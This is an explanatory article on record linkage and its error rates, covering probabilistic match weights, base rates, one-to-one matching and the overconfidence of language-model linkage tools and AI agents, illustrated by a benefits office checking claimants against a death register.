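# Linkage errors and overconfident conclusions when AI agents combine records about people

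## Linking records about people, and the two ways it fails

Record linkage is the task of deciding which records, in one or more databases, refer to the same person or thing. Computer scientists mostly call it entity resolution. Medical researchers link records to follow patients from a trial into later hospital stays, census offices to find people they have counted twice, and welfare agencies to learn whether someone they pay has died. Statisticians have used computers for this since the 1950s and have studied the resulting errors for about as long. AI agents are much newer. They are language models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as database queries and web search. An agent that answers a question about people from several databases has to link records along the way, often without anyone asking it to.

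### Why records need linking

If every source carried the same reliable number for each person, a simple database join would be enough to link the records, as Christen and Goiser point out in *Assessing Deduplication and Data Linkage Quality*. The Scandinavian countries come close. Each resident has one personal number for health care, courts, tax, military service and school, and Harron, Dibben and colleagues (2017) report in *Challenges in administrative data linkage for research* that linking records by this number produces only marginal error. Most countries have no such number. In the UK, tax and employment records carry the National Insurance number, English health records carry the NHS number, Scottish health records carry a different number, and education records do not reliably carry any of them. Even within one service, the number may not be enough, because identifiers such as the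 NHS number nearly always have some errors or gaps, as Harron (2022) notes in *Data linkage in medical research*.

So linkage usually has to rely on names, birth dates and addresses, which many people share. In 2016 Harris Health System in Houston reported 2,488 records under the name Maria Garcia, of which 231 shared a birth date. Some of these are probably duplicates, and *Advancing a Nationwide Patient Matching Strategy* (2018) uses the case to raise the question of how many, and which. According to Undark's *Why Is it So Hard to Match Patients With Their Medical Records?*, the same health system found nearly 70,000 instances of two or more patients with the same first name, last name and date of birth.

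People also move, marry and give their names differently to different offices. Binette and Steorts (2022), in *(Almost) all of entity resolution*, print a few public voter records from Durham, North Carolina. One woman's name appears twice, with the same age but different addresses, which looks like a voter who moved. A father and son on the list share a full name, and only their ages and the suffixes "Sr." and "Jr." distinguish them. Without those details, they too would look like one voter who moved. Harron and colleagues describe how a woman in Brazil with five names may appear under all five in one dataset and under only her first and last in another.

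Records also contain plain mistakes. In *Automatic Linkage of Vital Records* (1959), Newcombe, Kennedy and colleagues compared birth records from British Columbia with the parents' marriage records. When both records belonged to the same couple, at least one identifying detail disagreed in about 10% of cases for live births and 25% for stillbirths. A system that requires perfect agreement would miss all of those matches.

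### Matches and links

Two records are a *match* if they truly refer to the same person. They are a *link* if a person or program has decided that they do, and that decision may be wrong. Much of the literature doesn't distinguish the two terms and calls a wrong decision a "false match". The Australian government's guide *Data Integration Projects* does distinguish them, and notes that the set of links would ideally be identical to the set of matches but usually is not.

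The sets can differ in two ways. A *false link* joins the records of two different people. A *missed link* is a match that the system failed to link.

| | Same person (match) | Different people (non-match) |
|---|---|---|
| **System links the pair** | Correct link | False link |
| **System does not link the pair** | Missed link | Correctly rejected pair |

*Precision* is the share of links that are matches, or correct links divided by the total of the top row. *Recall* is the share of matches that the system linked, or correct links divided by the total of the left-hand column. Medical writers often call precision "positive predictive value" and recall "sensitivity".

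A system can do very well on precision and badly on recall. Bell, Saleh and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of an XGBoost-based privacy preserving record linkage system*, tested two ways of finding the records of 849,157 UCLA Health patients at Cedars-Sinai, another Los Angeles hospital system that many of UCLA's patients also use. The rule-based module in the hospitals' own software had a precision of 99.6% and a recall of 61.5%. It almost never linked records from two different people, but it missed nearly four matches in ten. The second method, a machine-learning system, compares scrambled identifiers so that neither hospital has to release names. At its strictest setting, it had an estimated precision of 100% and a recall of 30.6%. At its loosest, precision was 98.7% and recall was 96.8%.

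That is a good result for many purposes, but with 98.7% of about 245,000 links correct, roughly 3,000 patients are joined to somebody else's records. The recall figures are probably a little too high, because the researchers had no list of true matches and counted only patients whom at least one of the two systems had linked, which leaves out any match that both systems missed.

Two reviewers checked a sample by hand and found that the false links involved twins and people with similar common names who happened to share a birth date. The rule-based module missed links because of misspellings, compound surnames that one hospital had shortened, and changed phone numbers or addresses. It also missed links because it did not use Social Security numbers.

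Whether a false link or a missed link does the harm depends on what the link is for. A false link can put one patient's drug allergies into another's file. As an example of harm from missed links, Binette and Steorts cite Georgia's "exact match" law, which required a voter registration to agree exactly with a driver's or Social Security record. One typing error could put a genuine voter's registration on hold.

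### Why correct rejections say nothing

Neither precision nor recall includes the correctly rejected pairs, in the bottom right cell of the table. Rejecting a non-match is a correct decision, but both measures leave these pairs out because there are so many of them.

Christen and Goiser give a hypothetical example in which one file holds 5 million hospital patients, another holds 1 million people involved in car accidents, and 700,000 people are in both. Comparing every record in one file with every record in the other gives 5 trillion pairs, of which only 700,000 are matches. Suppose a system makes 900,000 links, 650,000 correct and 250,000 false, and misses the other 50,000 matches. Its precision is 72%, so more than one in four links joins records of two different people. Its accuracy, the share of all pairs it classified correctly, is 99.999994%.

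A program that linked no records would reach 99.999986% accuracy on the same files. The false positive rate, which divides false links by all non-matching pairs, has the same defect. It is 0.000005% for a system that got a quarter of a million people wrong.

Real systems first discard pairs of records that are unlikely to match, a step called blocking, for instance by comparing only records whose surnames sound alike. In a file of 175,211 records of mothers in New South Wales, blocking cut about 15 billion possible pairs to 759,773. Whether the discarded pairs count as "correctly rejected" changes the accuracy figure but not the links. Christen and Goiser conclude that linkage should not be judged by any measure that uses the number of correctly rejected pairs, and Harron likewise finds precision and recall more informative. A claim of "99.9% accuracy" is therefore almost no help in judging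 how many of a system's links are false.

### From punch cards to a theory

The term "record linkage" goes back to Halbert Dunn, who in 1946 described assembling the pages of each person's "Book of Life". In 1959, Newcombe and colleagues were the first to do this by computer without a shared identifier. They worked at Atomic Energy of Canada and the national statistics bureau, and wanted, among other things, to trace what eventually happened to people exposed to low levels of radiation. They tested their method by matching 34,138 births in 1955 against 114,471 marriages from the ten years up to then. The computer first brought together records whose surnames sounded alike, then added up the evidence from initials, birthplaces, ages and spellings. Rare agreements counted for more than common ones, so two records that each listed one spouse from Switzerland and the other from New Zealand were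 much stronger evidence of a link than two that each listed a couple born in British Columbia. The procedure found about 98.3% of the potential links, and about 0.7% of the links it made were false. Ten years later, Fellegi and Sunter formalized this approach in *Theory for Record Linkage*. Their rule scores each pair (the logarithm of the score is now known as the match weight), links pairs above an upper threshold, rejects those below a lower one, and leaves the rest for a person to inspect, a step called *clerical review*. They proved that, for error rates fixed in advance, this kind of rule leaves the fewest pairs undecided.

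Fellegi and Sunter observed that two different people can give rise to identical records, through errors or because the records hold too few details, and that one person can give rise to two different records. In those cases, the records alone can't settle whether they describe the same person. Newcombe and colleagues expected false links to grow in direct proportion to the size of the file they searched, since a bigger file contains more strangers whose details happen to match.

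### What an agent changes

In a conventional project, somebody picks the files, studies the quality of their fields and writes the linkage rules. Harron and colleagues describe this process as trial and error, with manual review of pairs and estimates of the error rates. To protect privacy, the people who link the records are often not the people who analyse them. The analysts may therefore learn little about how the records were linked, though at least one person has had the job of looking at the links.

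With an agent there may be no such person. A user types a question, and the agent works out which databases are relevant. *DSABench* (2026) tests this ability with 815 tasks. Each task offers about 66 candidate databases on average, of which about three are needed, and the agent must find them unaided. It then has to choose the fields to join on. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) draws on about two months of interviews and analysis with six companies building such agents, in fields including finance and healthcare. Identifiers for the same thing often had different formats in different databases, and some of the facts were in free text, which the agent had to turn into structured values before it could join anything.

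Each of these steps can contain a linkage decision. An agent that strips a prefix from an ID to make two columns match assumes that the remaining digits mean the same thing in both. An agent that reads "Mrs Garcia, moved here from Houston" in a case note and looks for her in another table makes a much bolder assumption. Neither assumption necessarily appears in the final answer.

It is hard to tell from these benchmarks how often agents make this mistake with records about people. They test many kinds of data questions, and *DSABench* lists high-stakes decisions among the things it does not assess. If an agent can also update a case file or send a letter, a doubtful link can become a decision about a person before any linkage specialist has seen it.

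### The benefits office

Checking payments against death records illustrates both errors well, and governments already do it on a large scale. The US Treasury's data-matching service, Do Not Pay, compares agencies' payment lists with the Social Security Administration's full file of deaths. GAO's *Social Security Death Data* (2026) cites the Treasury's estimate that access to the full file helped prevent, identify or recover $113.5 million in improper payments in 2024, at a cost of $4.6 million. *Treasury Buries Payments to the Deceased*, from the campaign group CAGW, reports that a law of February 2026 made that access permanent. From 2027, state agencies that run Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes, must check their lists against the file every quarter, according to Fortune (2025). Auditors had found about $289 million in Medicaid payments on behalf of dead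 enrollees in a selection of states alone.

The other error turns up in the death file itself. SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Beneficiaries Incorrectly Recorded as Deceased* (2026) reports that 12,504 of the 5.6 million deaths posted in 2025 were wrong. One cause is a technician typing the wrong Social Security number from a genuine death report, which in effect creates a false link between the death and a living stranger. People wrongly recorded as dead have had bank accounts closed, credit refused and tax refunds delayed.

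The running example is a simplified version of this check. A benefits office pays 10,000 claimants. It asks an agent to compare them with a death register of 1,000,000 entries and report who has died. 200 of the claimants have died, though the office does not know the number. The register has an entry for each of them and lists only people who have died. The two files share no reliable identifier, so the agent has to match people by name, birth date and address, and the files contain the usual misspellings and old addresses.

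Suppose a living claimant has the same name and birth date as a woman who died in another town. The agent finds the record of the death. The addresses differ, but the agent assumes the claimant moved, so it links the two records and marks her as deceased. The office stops her payments. She finds out when the rent is due, and must then prove to the office that she is alive, because her record is now linked to another woman's genuine death certificate.

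Another claimant died in the spring. His entry in the register has a misspelled surname, and the day and month of his birth are swapped. The agent finds no close enough match and leaves him off its list, so the office assumes he is alive. It keeps paying him each month, and because a dead claimant can't report the error, the office may not learn of it for years.

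## How the probability of a match is calculated

The benefits office has 10,000 claimants and a register of 1,000,000 deaths. When a claimant's details agree with an entry in the register, the model that Fellegi and Sunter published in 1969, together with Bayes' theorem, gives the probability that the two records describe the same person. This probability depends on how often each detail agrees when two records belong to the same person, how often it agrees when they don't, and how many matches there are to find.

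### Choosing which pairs to compare

Any claimant could in principle match any death record, which makes 10 billion possible pairs. Two files of 100,000 records each produce the same number, which Fellegi and Sunter thought was too many for the largest computers of their day to compare. Their remedy was blocking, which compares only some of the pairs and treats the rest as non-matches.

Computers are faster now, but analysts still block. McVeigh, Spahn and Murray (2019), in *Scaling Bayesian Probabilistic Record Linkage with Post-Hoc Blocking*, linked the printed voter lists of Alameda County, California, from 1932 and 1936, to find out how many people had changed party. The two lists make about 75 billion pairs. Keeping only pairs that agreed on the first three letters of the first name or of the surname left 850 million. (So many women had names starting with "Mar" that those needed a fourth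 letter.)

When records are blocked on a field, a match with an error in that field never reaches the comparison stage. *Revisiting the probabilistic method of record linkage* (2019) notes that these missed links are hard to count because they are scattered among an enormous number of pairs that nobody examined. A common defence is to block more than once, on different fields, so that a match missed when blocking on surname can be found when blocking on birth year. *Analysis of Linked Files* (Kamat and Gutman, 2024) lists this among several defences.

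### Comparing fields: m and u

For each remaining pair, the computer compares the records field by field. The simplest outcome is "agrees" or "disagrees", but finer outcomes are possible. *Probabilistic record linkage* (Sayers, Ben-Shlomo and colleagues, 2015) scores "Steele" against "Steel" at 0.83, because deleting one of the six letters in "Steele" gives "Steel". Fellegi and Sunter also allowed outcomes such as "the surnames agree, and both are Brown". A field that is blank in either record counts neither for nor against a match.

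Each field then gets two probabilities:

- *m* is the chance that the field agrees when the pair is a match. It falls short of 1 because of typing errors, moves and name changes, so it is mostly a measure of data quality.
- *u* is the chance that the field agrees when the pair is not a match. It depends on how many values the field can take and how evenly people are spread across them.

*Probabilistic linking to enhance deterministic algorithms and reduce linkage errors* gives values of m and u for English hospital records. Sex had an m of 0.9 and a u of 0.5, so agreement on sex is very weak evidence. Postcode had an m of only 0.68, presumably in large part because people move, but its u was 0.00001, so agreement on postcode is nearly as informative as agreement on the NHS number.

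The values for the benefits office are invented but realistic. The u for birth year is 1 in 80, and the u for day and month is 1 in 365.

| Field | m | u | Ratio if it agrees (m/u) | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.001 | 950 | +9.9 | −4.3 |
| First name | 0.95 | 0.01 | 95 | +6.6 | −4.3 |
| Birth year | 0.98 | 0.0125 | 78 | +6.3 | −5.6 |
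| Day and month of birth | 0.97 | 0.00274 | 354 | +8.5 | −5.1 |

The ratio m/u is a *likelihood ratio*. Agreement on surname is 950 times as likely for a match as for a non-match. For a disagreement, the ratio is (1 − m)/(1 − u), which is about 1/20 for surname.

Fellegi and Sunter assumed that the fields are independent of each other, both among matches and among non-matches. Under that assumption, the likelihood ratios for the fields can be multiplied together. The match weight is the sum of their logarithms. The table uses logarithms to base 2, so each extra point of weight doubles the likelihood ratio. Agreement on surname, first name and birth year gives a weight of 22.8, or a ratio of about 7 million. Agreement on all four fields gives a weight of 31.2, or a ratio of about 2.5 billion.

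The weights also show what went wrong with the claimant who died in the spring, whose register entry has a misspelled surname and the day and month of birth swapped. If the comparison allows only "agrees" and "disagrees", his total weight is 6.6 + 6.3 − 4.3 − 5.1 = 3.5, which is far too low to indicate a match, as the next step will show. The comparison can instead give near-miss spellings and swapped dates their own ratios. Suppose a one-letter difference in surname is 30 times more likely for a match than for a non-match, and a swapped day and month 10 times more likely. Then his total weight rises to about 21.

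### From weight to probability

Counting the pairs that agree on surname, first name and birth year shows why a likelihood ratio of 7 million isn't conclusive.

Of the 200 matches, a fraction of 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.98 agree on all three fields, which is about 177 pairs. Of the roughly 10 billion non-matches, a fraction of 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.0125, or one in 8 million, agree on all three by chance, which is 1,250 pairs. So the office would find about 1,427 pairs that agree on all three fields, of which 177 are matches. The match probability is 12%, and an agent that linked all these pairs would be wrong seven times out of eight.

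Bayes' theorem gives the same answer in one line:

odds of a match = (matches ÷ non-matches) × likelihood ratio

Before any comparison, the odds of a match are 200 to 10 billion, or 1 to 50 million. Multiplying these odds by 7.08 million gives 0.14 to 1, or a probability of 12%.

Comparing the day and month of birth as well raises the match probability to 98%. About 172 of the 177 matches also agree on these, but only 3 or 4 of the 1,250 chance agreements do.

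With a base rate of 1 in 50 million, a pair needs a weight of 25.6 to be as likely a match as not. The man with the misspelled surname had a weight of 3.5 under the strict comparison, which gives a probability of about 1 in 4 million. The more forgiving comparison raises the probability to about 4%, so even a method that handles typing errors well needs further evidence, such as an address, to identify his records as a match.

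Fellegi and Sunter's decision rule does not use the base rate, and they point out that the prior probability of a match does not enter their proof. The rule's two thresholds limit the share of non-matches that it links and the share of matches that it rejects. The theorem is correct, but its guarantee is easy to misread as a limit on the share of links that are false. A rule that links only one in ten million non-matching pairs still makes 1,000 false links in the benefits office's files, five times the number of true matches. Sayers and colleagues therefore recommend converting weights into probabilities, and Binette and Steorts also find the model easier to interpret that way.

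All of this applies whatever method compares the records. When a language model reads two records and finds them strikingly similar, it is judging something like the likelihood ratio. It can't convert that into the probability of a match without knowing how many other records were candidates.

Blocking doesn't change the result either, as long as nobody counts the same evidence twice. If the office compares only records with the same birth year, 125 million pairs remain, containing 196 of the 200 matches. The starting odds are much higher, but they already reflect agreement on birth year, so the weight must leave birth year out. A pair that agrees on every field then has the same 98% probability of being a match. An analyst who uses the higher starting odds and also adds the 6.3 points for birth year gets 99.97%.

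The living claimant shares a name and birth date with a woman who died in another town, but their addresses differ. If addresses behave like postcodes in the English hospital data, 32% of true matches also have different addresses, so the difference multiplies the odds of a match by about 0.32 and lowers the probability from 98% to 94%. It is therefore reasonable to guess that such a pair of records belongs to one woman who moved, but that guess is wrong for three or four people in these files, including this claimant.

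### Common names, few deaths, bigger files

The 98% belongs to an average surname, 200 deaths and files of a certain size. It changes if any of these do.

The u of 0.001 for surname is an average over all surnames. For a surname that 1% of people have, the chance of accidental agreement is ten times higher, the likelihood ratio is ten times lower, and the match probability for full agreement drops from 98% to 83%. For a surname that one person in 100,000 has, it rises to 99.98%. Agreement on name and birth year alone would then give a match probability of 93%, compared with 12% for the average claimant. Fellegi and Sunter built this into their weights, and in practice analysts often group the names. *Linkage, Evaluation and Analysis of National Electronic Healthcare Data* describes giving surnames that begin with Z more weight than surnames that begin with S. A system that uses one weight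 for every surname will overestimate the match probability for common surnames and underestimate it for rare ones.

The other changes alter the base rate but not the weight. Every row of this table covers pairs that agree on all four fields.

| Files | Matches that agree | Non-matches that agree | Match probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 172 | 3.4 | 98% |
| 20 dead claimants instead of 200 | 17 | 3.4 | 83% |
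| Register ten times larger, still 200 dead claimants | 172 | 34 | 83% |
| Both files and the number of dead claimants ten times larger | 1,716 | 343 | 83% |
| Both files and the number of dead claimants a hundred times larger | 17,158 | 34,250 | 33% |

With 20 deaths, the number of chance agreements stays the same, because it depends on the strangers in the files. There are fewer true matches, so a larger share of the matches are false. If an office runs the check every month, the first run may find years of unreported deaths, and later runs only the few since the previous run. The same rule therefore becomes less reliable over time unless the office also removes old deaths from the register it searches.

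The last two rows explain why false links multiply as files grow. If both files become ten times larger, there are ten times as many matches but a hundred times as many pairs of strangers. For a single claimant, the chance of being dead hasn't changed, but the register now holds ten times as many strangers who might share her details. *Revisiting the probabilistic method of record linkage* centres its analysis on this and relates the error rates to the number of such "neighbours" a record has.

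It also means a small trial is misleading. If the office had tested its agent on 1,000 claimants and 100,000 death records, pairs that agreed fully would have been matches 99.8% of the time. *Big Data is not the New Oil* (2021) lists common misconceptions about population data, including the belief that error rates don't depend on database size. It adds that researchers mostly develop linkage methods on small public or synthetic files, because they rarely have access to large real ones, and that the results may not carry over.

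More data about each person would make linkage more accurate, but a better algorithm may not. *Theoretical Limits of Record Linkage and Microclustering* (2017) analyzes a simplified mathematical model in which records are continuous measurements. It finds that accurate linkage is effectively impossible unless the records of different people are extremely far apart, and argues that this result applies broadly.

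### Estimating m and u without known matches

So far m and u have been given, but in a real project they have to be estimated without knowing which pairs are matches. This is hardly a problem for u. Nearly all pairs are non-matches, so the share of all pairs that agree on a field is a good estimate. It is harder to estimate m and the number of matches, because no one can count the matches or how often they agree.

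This problem can be solved because matching pairs tend to agree on several fields at once. If the two files had nobody in common and the fields were independent, multiplying the four u values would lead the office to expect three or four pairs to agree on all four fields. It would find about 175, and matches are the obvious source of the excess. Fellegi and Sunter showed that three independent fields are enough to solve for all the unknowns, because there are seven (three m's, three u's and the number of matches) and a computer can directly count seven proportions, such as the share of pairs that agree on the first two fields.

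Most analysts now use the *expectation-maximization* or EM algorithm instead, which *Fast Bayesian Record Linkage With Record-Specific Disagreement Parameters* (2020) calls the standard approach outside Bayesian statistics. It works like this:

1. Guess values for m, u and the proportion of matches.
2. Use them to calculate a match probability for every pair.
3. Treat each probability as a fraction of a match, so that a pair at 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a match and 0.2 of a non-match. Recalculate m as the share of these fractional matches in which the field agrees, u as the same share for the fractional non-matches, and the proportion of matches from the total.
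4. Go back to step 2, and stop when the values no longer change.

The algorithm needs no labelled pairs. It divides the pairs into the two groups that best account for the pattern of agreements, but these may not be the matches and the non-matches. Sadinle (2016), in *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage*, observes that it will find two groups even if the files have no one in common. He also reports conditions for good results that William Winkler of the US Census Bureau drew from experience with large files: more than 5% of the compared pairs should be matches, the two groups should be well separated, typing errors should be few, and there should be extra fields to make up for errors in others. With 200 matches, the benefits office would have to compare fewer than 4,000 pairs to meet the first condition, which would take extremely strict blocking when it starts with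 10 billion.

McVeigh and colleagues give an example of EM going wrong. They compared 34 census records with 45 records from a follow-up survey of the same small Italian area, using three fields: two consonants of the family name, sex, and level of education. EM gave a weight of +2.7 to pairs that agreed on sex and education but not family name, and −0.9 to pairs that agreed on family name and sex but not education. The true matches are unknown, but education is unlikely to identify a person better than a family name does. EM had probably found a group of pairs with similar education and labelled it "matches".

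Another way to estimate m is to use records that share an identifier. *Linkage, Evaluation and Analysis of National Electronic Healthcare Data* describes treating records with the same NHS or hospital number as matches, measuring how often their other fields agreed, and then refining the values through repeated manual inspection. However, people whose numbers are on file may have fewer errors in their records generally, in which case m will be too high for everyone else.

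Errors in u and m have different effects. If the true u for surname is ten times the estimate, each surname agreement raises the odds of a match ten times too much, and a pair given a 98% probability of matching should have been given 83%. If the true m is 0.85 and not 0.95, the weight given to agreements hardly changes, but matching records disagree on surname three times as often as the system assumes. Each disagreement then lowers the odds about three times too much, and the system misses links.

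### When fields agree together

The independence assumption has two parts. Among matches, an error in the name must not make an error in the address more likely. Among non-matches, two people who share a name must be no more likely than others to share an address. Neither is quite true, and the second fails badly for families, whose members often share both a surname and an address.

Twins are the clearest case. Suppose the benefits office adds postcode to its fields, using the values from the English hospital data, and a pair of records agrees on surname, full date of birth and postcode but disagrees on first name only. Multiplying the ratios gives a match probability above 99.9%, because two strangers would almost never agree on all of those fields, but the calculation doesn't account for twins. About six true matches would show this pattern, for example because someone went by a middle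 name. If six claimants had a twin who died while living at the same postcode, about half the links with this pattern would be false.

Fathers and sons who share a name cause the same trouble when a date of birth is missing. A widow usually shares her late husband's surname and address, which can make her look like a match for his record in a file of deaths. Weaker dependence between fields is common. Sayers and colleagues mention that a shared postcode makes a shared street likely. First names go in and out of fashion, so people born in the same year are more likely than average to share one. A woman whose surname is Garcia is also more likely than average to be called Maria, so multiplying the frequencies of the two names underestimates the number of Maria Garcias.

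Fellegi and Sunter thought that linkage would be quite robust to dependence between fields, provided the files hold enough identifying information, although they conceded that the weights could no longer be interpreted as probabilities. If dependence inflates the weights of most high-scoring pairs by similar amounts, the pairs stay in the same order, and an analyst who chooses a threshold by inspecting them will still choose a sensible one. But the model's probabilities will be too high, so someone who acts on a reported "99.9%" may accept a match that is less certain than it appears.

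Statisticians have also built models that allow fields to depend on each other. Kamat and Gutman list several, along with a test of the independence assumption. These models can correct for the dependence between street and postcode. For twins, the better remedy is usually a rule that flags a pair of records when the first names clearly differ and everything else is identical.

### One person, one match

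The model also calculates each pair's match probability without taking the other pairs into account. A person dies only once, so if the register has no duplicates, each claimant matches at most one entry, and each entry matches at most one claimant.

Suppose two claimants have the same name and birth date, and one entry in the death register agrees with both. Scoring each pair separately gives each a match probability of 98%, so the office would stop both women's payments because of one death. At most one of the two links can be right, so the probabilities should add up to no more than 100%, but they add up to 196%. *Fast Bayesian Record Linkage With Record-Specific Disagreement Parameters* reports that sums above 100% are frequent.

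The Californian voter lists record a carpenter named William E. Brown at 6401 Outlook Avenue in both 1932 and 1936. FastLink, a program that fits the Fellegi-Sunter model by EM, gave this pair of records a probability of 1.00. It also gave 1.00 to a match between the carpenter and a William E. Brown on Romany Road who was a title examiner, and 0.97 to a match with a William Brown who was a musician and had no address on file. The carpenter's probabilities across all candidates add up to almost 4. The program keeps only the best candidate, so it got the right answer. But McVeigh and colleagues point out that if the carpenter had not registered in 1936, it would have linked him to one of the others with the same confidence.

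The simplest repair is a greedy method that links the pair with the highest score, removes both records, and repeats with the rest. *A Bayesian Approach to Linking Data Without Unique Identifiers* (2020) warns that this can produce a poor result overall. Suppose claimant A scores 20 with entry 1 and 19 with entry 2, while claimant B scores 18 with entry 1 and 2 with entry 2. The greedy method links A to entry 1, which leaves B with entry 2, for a total of 22. Linking A to entry 2 and B to entry 1 gives 37. In 1989 Matthew Jaro proposed choosing the set of links with the highest total score, a standard optimization problem that computers solve quickly, and then discarding any links that score too low.

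Jaro's method chooses which links to make, but it doesn't correct their probabilities. In the case of the two claimants and one death, it would link one of the women to the death, using a tie-break if necessary, and that link would still have a probability of 98%.

Bayesian one-to-one matching builds the restriction into the model. The model assigns probabilities to complete arrangements of links instead of judging each pair separately, and arrangements that use a record twice are impossible. There are too many arrangements to list, so the computer samples them. In Sadinle's version, it goes through the records of one file in turn. For each record, it draws at random either a partner from the records in the other file that are still free, with chances proportional to the likelihood ratios, or "no partner". After thousands of rounds, a pair's match probability is the share of rounds in which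 the computer linked it. This model describes what the office knows much better, giving the two claimants about 49.5% each and leaving 1% for the possibility that the dead woman was neither of them.

The base rate affects the match probability through the chance of drawing "no partner". In Sadinle's model, this chance is larger when few other records have partners. He compares this with a simpler model that leaves out the number of matches found so far and makes more false links when the files have few people in common. The choice between these models is important for a death check, where 98% of claimants should have no partner.

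McVeigh and colleagues compared a model of this type with fastLink on the voter lists. A reviewer who didn't know which method had made each link judged 800 links by hand. Excluding links that were too uncertain to judge, they estimated that 11% of the Bayesian model's links were false and 27% of fastLink's, even though the Bayesian model made more links (about 132,000 against 79,000). Almost all of the difference came from people whose address had changed, among whom the rates were 6% and 46%. The one-to-one rule shouldn't be credited with the whole improvement, because fastLink also estimated a separate m and u for each of 123 blocks and restricted their values in ways that didn't suit these data.

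The rule also doesn't make up for missing information. Another carpenter named William E. Brown, on High Street in 1932, has no obvious counterpart in 1936. The Bayesian model gave him a 64% chance of being William M. Brown, a carpenter on Woolsey Street, although the middle initial and address are both different. That counts as a link at the 50% cut-off McVeigh and colleagues used, but William M. may simply have been the closest match still available.

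The one-to-one rule is also reliable only if neither file contains duplicates. If a claimant is listed twice under two spellings, one death should end both payments, but a one-to-one model allows it to end only one.

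## How language models judge a match, and how far to trust their confidence

A language model can compare two records without the counts used to calculate a match probability. It reads both records as text and returns a verdict or a score based on what its training data contained about names, places and organizations. This helps with records that field-by-field comparison handles badly, but the score is not a match probability, even when it looks like one.

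### Retrieve, compare, decide

Running a language model on all 10 billion of the benefits office's pairs would take far too long, so most systems first draw up a shortlist for each record. Dasanaike (2026), in *EnsembleLink*, describes a free program that does this in three steps:

1. **Retrieve.** An *embedding model* turns every record into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each record in the first file, the program looks up the 30 records in the second file with the closest numbers. It also looks up the 30 that share the most short sequences of letters. The first search can find "Oklahoma City" for "OKC", and the second can find "Montgomery" for "Montegomery".
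2. **Compare.** Another model, called a *cross-encoder*, processes the record together with each candidate on the shortlist and scores how well the two fit.
3. **Decide.** The program picks the candidate with the highest score.

The shortlist serves the same purpose as blocking and can lose matches in the same way, though this is rare for ordinary names. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, 2026) reports tests of a later version in which the shortlist lacked the right record for 3 of 2,000 American voters and for about 8% of names written in one language and listed in another.

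The later version also combines the cross-encoders' score with simpler measures of spelling and similarity. It has no known matches against which to check each measure's reliability, so it gives more weight to those that usually agree with the others.

A program called fuzzylink uses a large language model to label whether selected pairs of names refer to the same thing. It uses these labels as training data to fit a formula that converts the similarity of two names into a match probability. It then has the model label more of the pairs that the formula leaves most uncertain, refits the formula, and repeats. Unlike EnsembleLink, it therefore returns a probability for each pair.

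An agent that queries a database and picks from the results follows the same three steps, but nobody designed the first one. If it searches the death register for an exact surname, its shortlist will leave out the man who died in the spring, because his surname is misspelled there.

### What a language model adds and what it lacks

Programs such as fastLink compare names by their letters. By one common measure, "Robert" and "Roberta" have a similarity of 0.97, while "Robert" and "Bob" have 0.50. EnsembleLink correctly linked "Tony" to "Anthony", the Spanish party Podemos to "We Can", and Airlines for America to the name it used until 2011, the Air Transport Association of America.

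In the first round of tests, EnsembleLink found the right voter record for 99% of Californian political candidates, compared with 96.5% for a re-implementation of fuzzylink and 23% for fastLink. When the task was to link the names of political parties in 32 countries to English translations, the figures were 84%, 39% and 10% respectively. These tasks mostly offered a single name to compare, so they are a poor test of fastLink, which was built to combine evidence from several fields.

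The advantage nearly disappears on ordinary records about people. Dasanaike searched among a million voters, by name and birth year, for North Carolina voters who had moved house between 2023 and 2025. The results below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number out of 100. Splink is another program that fits the Fellegi-Sunter model.

| Task | EnsembleLink | fuzzylink | fastLink | Splink |
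|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters who moved | 97.5 | 97.1 | 96.7 | 97.4 |
| People, places and organizations across six languages | 75.9 | 66.6 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

A simulation with altered voter records tested each kind of difference separately. Only EnsembleLink could handle records where first and last names were swapped or where one file had the names in Cyrillic. fastLink and Splink did four to six points better than EnsembleLink on nicknames, which people often give as a reason to use language models. This is probably because a matching surname and birth year were enough to identify most of these voters without the first name.

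The language model usually lacks the base rate, u and the size of the files. Its training data may have led it to treat Garcia as a common surname, but it has no count of the Garcias in this register. File size still affects its results. When Dasanaike searched for voters among 10,000 records, EnsembleLink ranked the right record first 99.9% of the time. Among a million records, this fell to 97.6%, making errors about 24 times as common.

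EnsembleLink has a partial substitute for u, because its confidence measure depends partly on the gap between the best and second-best candidates. If the register lists five women called Maria Garcia with the same birth year, the gap is small and the confidence low. But this doesn't help a living claimant who has the same name and birth date as a woman who died in another town. The register contains only one such woman, so the gap is large and the program assigns high confidence to a false link.

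### When the right person isn't in the file

The first version of EnsembleLink always returns its best candidate. Given the benefits office's files, it would match all 10,000 claimants to death records. This didn't lower its test scores, because every record in the tests had a match.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, gave an agent profiles of 338 users of the online forum Hacker News, with names and links removed, and asked it to identify them. It named the right person for 226, the wrong person for 25, and nobody for 86. The published counts leave one profile unaccounted for. The agent's precision, the share of the names it gave that were correct, was 90%, with a margin of error from 86% to 93%. All 338 people had publicly linked their accounts to their real identities, so the researchers could check the agent's answers. Those public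 links probably also made these people easier to identify than most.

The researchers point out that precision would be lower if some of the people had no match to find, and give a formula for it:

precision = πT ÷ (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of searches that have a true match. T is the share of those searches that end with the right person, and W is the share that end with the wrong one. F is the share of searches *without* a true match that end with any answer. This is the base rate calculation again, with searches for people in place of pairs of records. When π is 1, F drops out of the formula, so a test in which everyone has a match can't measure how often a system links people who have no match.

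Dasanaike measured F by deleting the true records of one in five of the North Carolina voters. The first two columns of figures come from that test. The last column applies those figures to the benefits office, where only 2% of claimants have died. It leaves out the few dead claimants whom a program would link to the wrong entry.

| Program | Precision in the test (80% have a match) | Share of voters without a match that it linked (F) | Precision if 2% have a match |
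|---|---|---|---|
| fuzzylink | 99.6% | 1.0% | 66% |
| fastLink | 99.2% | 1.8% | 51% |
| EnsembleLink | 97.9% | 6.5% | 23% |
| Splink | 97.3% | 8.8% | 18% |

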